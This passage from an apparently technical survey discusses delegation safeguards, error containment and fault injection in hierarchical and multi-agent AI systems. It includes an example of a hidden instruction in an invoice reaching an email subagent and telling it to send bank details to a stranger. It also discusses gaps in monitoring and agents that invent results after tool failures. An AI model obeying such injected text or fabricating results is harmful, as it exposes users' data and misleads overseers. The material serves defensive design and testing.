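Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that dividing up a task is only part of delegation. They describe hierarchical reinforcement learning as a form of delegation in which the controller learns to divide the task well, but say it "lacks explicit mechanisms for handling sub-policy failures".

This criticism is fair for the basic options framework but less so for the field as a whole. Researchers have added timeouts, backup policies and emergency options, though only one system at a time. The language-model methods above have few such safeguards. HiPER can only choose another subgoal, and HiMAC ends the run.

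*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent delegating part of its task pass on only the permissions that part requires. For high-stakes work, permissions would last only as long as the task and might need human approval. If an agent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions, along with any it had passed on.

In the invoice example, suppose one invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the company's bank details to a stranger. The reader subagent can't carry it out because it has no email tool. But if it copies the instruction into its report, the instruction may reach the email subagent, which can. Narrow permissions only limit what each subagent can do by itself, so the designer also has to control what the subagents pass to one another.

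Accountability becomes difficult when delegation forms a chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no way to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's performance. A then needs to judge only whether B is a reliable monitor, perhaps by relying on a third party's certificate. The signature proves who wrote the report, but not that it is correct. If B and C are copies of the same model, B may overlook the mistakes that C tends to make.

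Monitoring can cover the result alone or the whole process. Checking only the result takes less work, but it may reveal problems too late in long or critical tasks. Reading a subagent's reasoning gives earlier warning, though Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it. They also want the orchestrator to delegate a task only if it can check the outcome, and otherwise to keep dividing the task until it can. For example, it would have to divide "prepare the accounts" into tasks such as "list every invoice with its amount", which a program could check by comparing the list with the files.

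The response to a failure would depend on whether the subagent's actions can be undone. If the invoice reader fails, the orchestrator can give the job to another subagent, since reading files changes nothing. Sending an email is irreversible, so if something goes wrong during that step, the system should stop or ask a person. A designer could reduce the risk by having one subagent draft the email and requiring approval before another sends it.

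Automatic reassignment can leave two barely qualified subagents passing a job back and forth, or let one failure set off a long series of reassignments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and higher fees for repeated delegation, which would act much like the deliberation cost for options. They also want agents to question a request that is technically permitted but unclear in context. A subagent that reliably did this would supply something like the missing initiation set, because it would refuse to start when the instruction's assumptions were false.

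Tomašev and colleagues propose these mechanisms without experiments to show how well they work. Some, such as narrow permissions that expire, are ordinary security practice and should carry over easily. Others depend on the language models' judgement. A subagent has to question requests enough to refuse the jobs it should, without constantly interrupting the people it is supposed to help. All of the mechanisms add overhead, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-risk tasks an agent may do better to skip them and do the work itself.

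## Measuring whether a hierarchy helps and contains errors

A hierarchy can improve an agent's performance without containing its faults. Liu and Jing's agents with eight options, for example, reached their goals much sooner than agents with one, although each option was no less faulty. A hierarchy can also contain faults without improving performance, and a designer might accept slower deliveries from a robot whose failures are brief and easy to trace. Performance and containment therefore need separate tests, and both tests need a flat agent for comparison.

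### Where the performance gain comes from

By 2019, hierarchical agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Researchers had several explanations, but a hierarchy changes how an agent explores and how it learns at the same time, which made the explanations hard to separate. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four of them:

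| Possible benefit | Reasoning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over longer steps | The controller makes fewer decisions, so rewards reach early ones sooner | Helped, but a flat agent could get the same benefit |
| Learning from meaningful actions | The value of "go two metres east" is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque | Negligible |
| Exploring over longer stretches | An agent that keeps to one course covers more ground | Important, for flat agents too |
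| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random destinations are more useful than random torques | Important, for flat agents too |

In the tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with and without a maze. The main hierarchical agent was HIRO, whose controller set a new subgoal every ten steps.

The first experiment varied this interval separately for learning and for exploration. On two tasks, the controller had to learn from intervals longer than one step, but lengthening them further brought no clear benefit. Longer intervals for exploration tended to help on three tasks. But an agent that set a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, so interval length couldn't explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

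Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse even with this data. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as it learned from the rewards of three steps at a time. A flat agent that learned this way from only its own experience made almost no progress.

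The last experiment gave flat agents a better way to explore. In one version, the agent switched at random between a policy that learned the task, which had control 80% of the time, and a policy that learned to reach random goals. In the other, it switched at random among five policies that all learned the task. Neither version had a controller, yet each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

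A designer could therefore use this kind of exploration in training and then install only the task policy in the robot. Keeping a hierarchy in the finished robot would need another justification, such as containment. Nachum and colleagues also found that performance was consistently worse when they merged an agent's separate networks into one. This is encouraging for containment, because the separation that helps keep corrections local also helped the agent learn.

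Their conclusions apply to hierarchies with fixed intervals on a small set of tasks. They did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, where hierarchy might help more.

### When options slow an agent down

Jong, Hester and Stone examined the benefits of options in small grid worlds in 2008. According to Nachum and colleagues, that work also identified exploration as a key benefit, but only with options specially designed using a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Most of the remaining gain came from replaying stored experience, which a flat agent can do too.

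Badly chosen options can make exploration worse. Suppose an agent in one of the four rooms chooses at random among four single-step moves and two hallway options, and each option takes five steps. A third of its choices are options, but they take up 10 of every 14 steps. This helps if the goal is in another room, but if the goal is in the middle of the current room, the options keep taking the agent away from it. The agent also has six choices to evaluate in each state instead of four.

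Sutton and colleagues' agents with only hallway options had this problem, and Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent also initially learned more slowly than a flat agent.

Other recent results favour hierarchy more strongly. Kobayashi and colleagues found a gain on long sequences of subgoals, though better exploration probably explains much of it. With language models, part of HiPER's advantage came from its prompt, which a flat method can also use.

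In offline learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't explore, so a hierarchy that helps there must make learning easier in some other way. Researchers are trying to get that benefit without keeping the hierarchy, as in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025).

### Error amplification in agent teams

The most widely comparable figures on error containment come from teams of language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Agents in independent teams worked without communicating, and the system then combined their answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. Every arrangement had the same total budget of text for reasoning.

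The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark. It reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limited this to 4.4 times. It defined amplification as

A = (team's failure rate) / (single agent's failure rate)

These figures can't be average failure ratios under that definition. In the later version, which covers 260 combinations and six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every time would have an amplification of only 1/0.534 = 1.87.

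The later version keeps the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 but calls them "trace-level" amplification, measured by analysing the text that the agents produced as they worked. It treats amplification at the level of whole tasks as a separate measure. The last column below applies the original formula to the average success rates:

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to single agent |
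|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

By either measure, central coordination contains errors better than independent work does, but no better than a single agent. On a third measure in the same paper, teams whose members or orchestrator checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, on average. An engineer therefore has to decide what counts as an error before comparing designs. The trace-level figures had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency.

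Central coordination reduced some kinds of error more than others. Centralized teams left out relevant context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. But teamwork also introduced misunderstandings between agents, in 1.8% of cases for centralized teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones.

The later version still reports losses on sequential tasks. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for centralized teams and 17.0% for independent ones. Across all four kinds of team, the relative loss ranged from 39% to 70%. Each action in PlanCraft changes the inventory available to the next, much as each of a robot's sub-policies starts from the state the previous one left. On financial analysis, where agents can study costs and revenues separately, central coordination raised success from 34.9% to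 63.1%.

Kim and colleagues attribute much of these losses to messages that used up a fixed budget for reasoning. The robot might not have the same losses, because its controller can select open-door without writing a message. Their most robust finding was that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. They used models from 2025 and earlier, so current models would pass that threshold on more of these tasks.

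### Teams with a deliberately faulty member

Kim and colleagues measured errors that arose naturally. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced faults deliberately to find out how far one faulty agent affects the rest. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice, or intercepted its messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences.

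One study tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging answers, with one faulty agent at a time. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains where each agent passed its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for its two methods, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The three structures ranked in the same order for both methods and both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

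The advantage probably came from having several answers to compare. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debated and a third judged, so the judge could choose a sound answer over a faulty one. A delivery robot's controller has nothing to compare if it runs only one open-door option. To get similar protection, a designer would need a second way to open doors and a reliable way to tell which one had worked.

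Faults in agents higher in the hierarchy did more harm. A two-agent programming team scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. A simulated software company scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

Kim and colleagues found that, in all three families of models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. With Claude models, for example, the success rates on a web-browsing benchmark were 42% and 37%. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Huang and colleagues, because a weak orchestrator may still give sensible instructions, whereas Huang and colleagues made theirs give bad ones. An engineer who tests only less capable controllers could therefore underestimate the damage from a defective one.

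The choice of fault also affects the result. When the share of faulty lines rose from 40% to 60%, three systems did better because the errors became obvious enough for other agents to ask for corrections. Some of these corrections also fixed existing mistakes. But a false comment in the code that the bug had been corrected led all six systems to accept the faulty code.

In one programming chain, a faulty coder agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector to correct messages between agents. This raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The other agents could catch the coder's mistakes because they used the same model and could do its job. An option that only crosses a room can't check one that turns a door handle in this way, because it can't do that job.

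### Finding the responsible agent and step

Containing errors also requires being able to tell which component caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this from a log. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each one. The labelling took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

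They looked for the "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several, they counted the earliest. In the earlier example of the stiff handle, either level could have prevented the delay, but the controller is at fault under this rule because it acted first. The rule makes scoring possible, but an engineer who always followed it might never improve the grip.

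With GPT-4o, giving the model the whole log at once was the best way to identify the agent responsible for a failure, and it worked 53.5% of the time. Showing the log one step at a time was the best way to identify the responsible step, but it worked only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy fell as logs got longer and was close to zero for logs with 93 to 130 steps. The methods were more useful across many failures, where they correctly identified the agent that caused the most.

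Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used the same benchmark and found these best scores among models that they simply prompted for an answer:

| Logs | Average length | Agent identified | Step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| From automatically built teams | 9 steps | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| From a hand-built team | 29 steps | 82.1% | 39.3% |

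The scores for the longer logs appear to come from only 28 failures, so they are imprecise. Zheng and colleagues also found that smaller models' activations contained more information than their answers. One 7-billion-parameter model identified the step in 14.3% of the short logs with the best prompt, while a simple classifier trained on its activations identified it in 47.6%.

A model trained specifically for the job can help too. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained one to evaluate each step together with the steps around it and the agent that took it. On a different set of failures, it identified the agent 81.0% of the time and the step 63.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model.

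Finding which agent caused a failure is consistently easier than finding which step did, which is a reason to prefer designs with clearly separate parts. An engineer who knows that the open-door sub-policy is at fault can retrain or disable it without finding the exact motor command. But even the best of these methods identify the wrong agent in nearly a fifth of cases, so automatically disabling a component after a single failure would often remove one that works.

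### A fault-injection test

These experiments suggest that an engineer could compare a hierarchical agent with a flat one by breaking one sub-policy on purpose and measuring what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains why this is better than waiting for faults to occur in use, where many are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing to reproduce. Breaking a component on purpose also removes most of the uncertainty over labels, since the engineer knows which component is broken.

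For the delivery robot, the test could work as follows:

1. Train a hierarchical robot and a flat one until they complete about the same share of deliveries. Give both the same sensors and the same shield, if there is one.
2. Choose a fault that can affect both. The flat robot has no open-door option to break, but a filter can halve the turning force whenever either robot's arm touches a handle. In the hierarchical robot, this breaks open-door and nothing else.
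3. Run each delivery twice from the same starting position, once with the fault and once without it.
4. Record completed deliveries, safety violations, the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and whether reviewers identify the cause from the log.

Software for teams of language-model agents already supports paired runs like these. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and produces matching records with and without the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records from five systems, covering ten types of fault, which engineers can use to test detection methods.

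The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. They assume 1,000 deliveries in each condition, with learning switched off:

| Measure (invented figures) | Hierarchical robot | Flat robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed without the fault | 950 | 940 |
| Deliveries completed with the fault | 760 | 705 |
| Share of deliveries retained | 80% | 75% |
| Violations without the fault | 4 | 5 |
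| Violations with the fault | 24 | 20 |
| Median time to detection | 30 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Cause correctly identified | 70% | 40% |

The hierarchical robot retains more of its deliveries, but the fault adds 20 violations to its total, compared with 15 for the flat robot. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7 if violations occur independently. Because violations are rare, the engineer would need more than 8,000 deliveries in each condition to confirm a difference of this size, far more than a comparison of late deliveries would need.

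Reviewers choose among four possible causes (driving, opening doors, docking and the choice of route), so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They do better than guessing when they have the hierarchical robot's log, but they still blame the wrong part in 30% of cases.

The engineer can then give the flat robot whatever might explain the difference, as Nachum and colleagues did for exploration. Suppose the hierarchical robot raises an alarm when open-door reaches its 30-second limit. If a timer that starts when the flat robot touches a handle also cuts its detection time to 30 seconds, the timer explains the faster detection. De Cooman and Suykens similarly found that braking limits prevented crashes in a flat agent as well as in hierarchical ones.

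The test should also vary how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A permanent fault tests whether the robot can find another route, and a transient one tests whether it starts using the door again afterwards. The study compared agents by the share of their fault-free score they retained under faults, as in the table above. The larger of its two models retained no larger share than the smaller one, so a more capable controller may not contain faults any better.

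It also matters whether a fault produces a visible error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), language-model agents sometimes invented results even after a tool reported an error. When the tool returned an incomplete result without warning, they had no error message to respond to. The robot's equivalent is a sensor that reports every door as open. Open-door would stop at once and record a success, and cross-room would then drive into the shut door. Reviewers might identify the cause in only 15% of these cases (another invented figure), which is worse than guessing, because they would see open-door's success in the log and blame cross-room.

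To test whether a fault damages other components through learning, the engineer can switch learning back on, train both robots for 10,000 deliveries with the weakened grip, and then remove the fault. Suppose success on routes without doors has fallen from 98% to 97% for the hierarchical robot and from 97% to 91% for the flat one. The hierarchy has protected the robot's driving, but the hierarchical robot's controller may still avoid doors it could now open. The engineer should therefore also count the deliveries it takes to start using them again.

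Finally, the engineer should break the controller, for example by swapping two room numbers in the description it works from, and make the same swap in the flat robot's state. Every sub-policy will then succeed while the parcels go to the wrong rooms. The engineer should count collisions separately from failed deliveries to find out whether limits inside the sub-policies still keep the robot safe. Ahmad and colleagues' test with a random controller did not count them separately.
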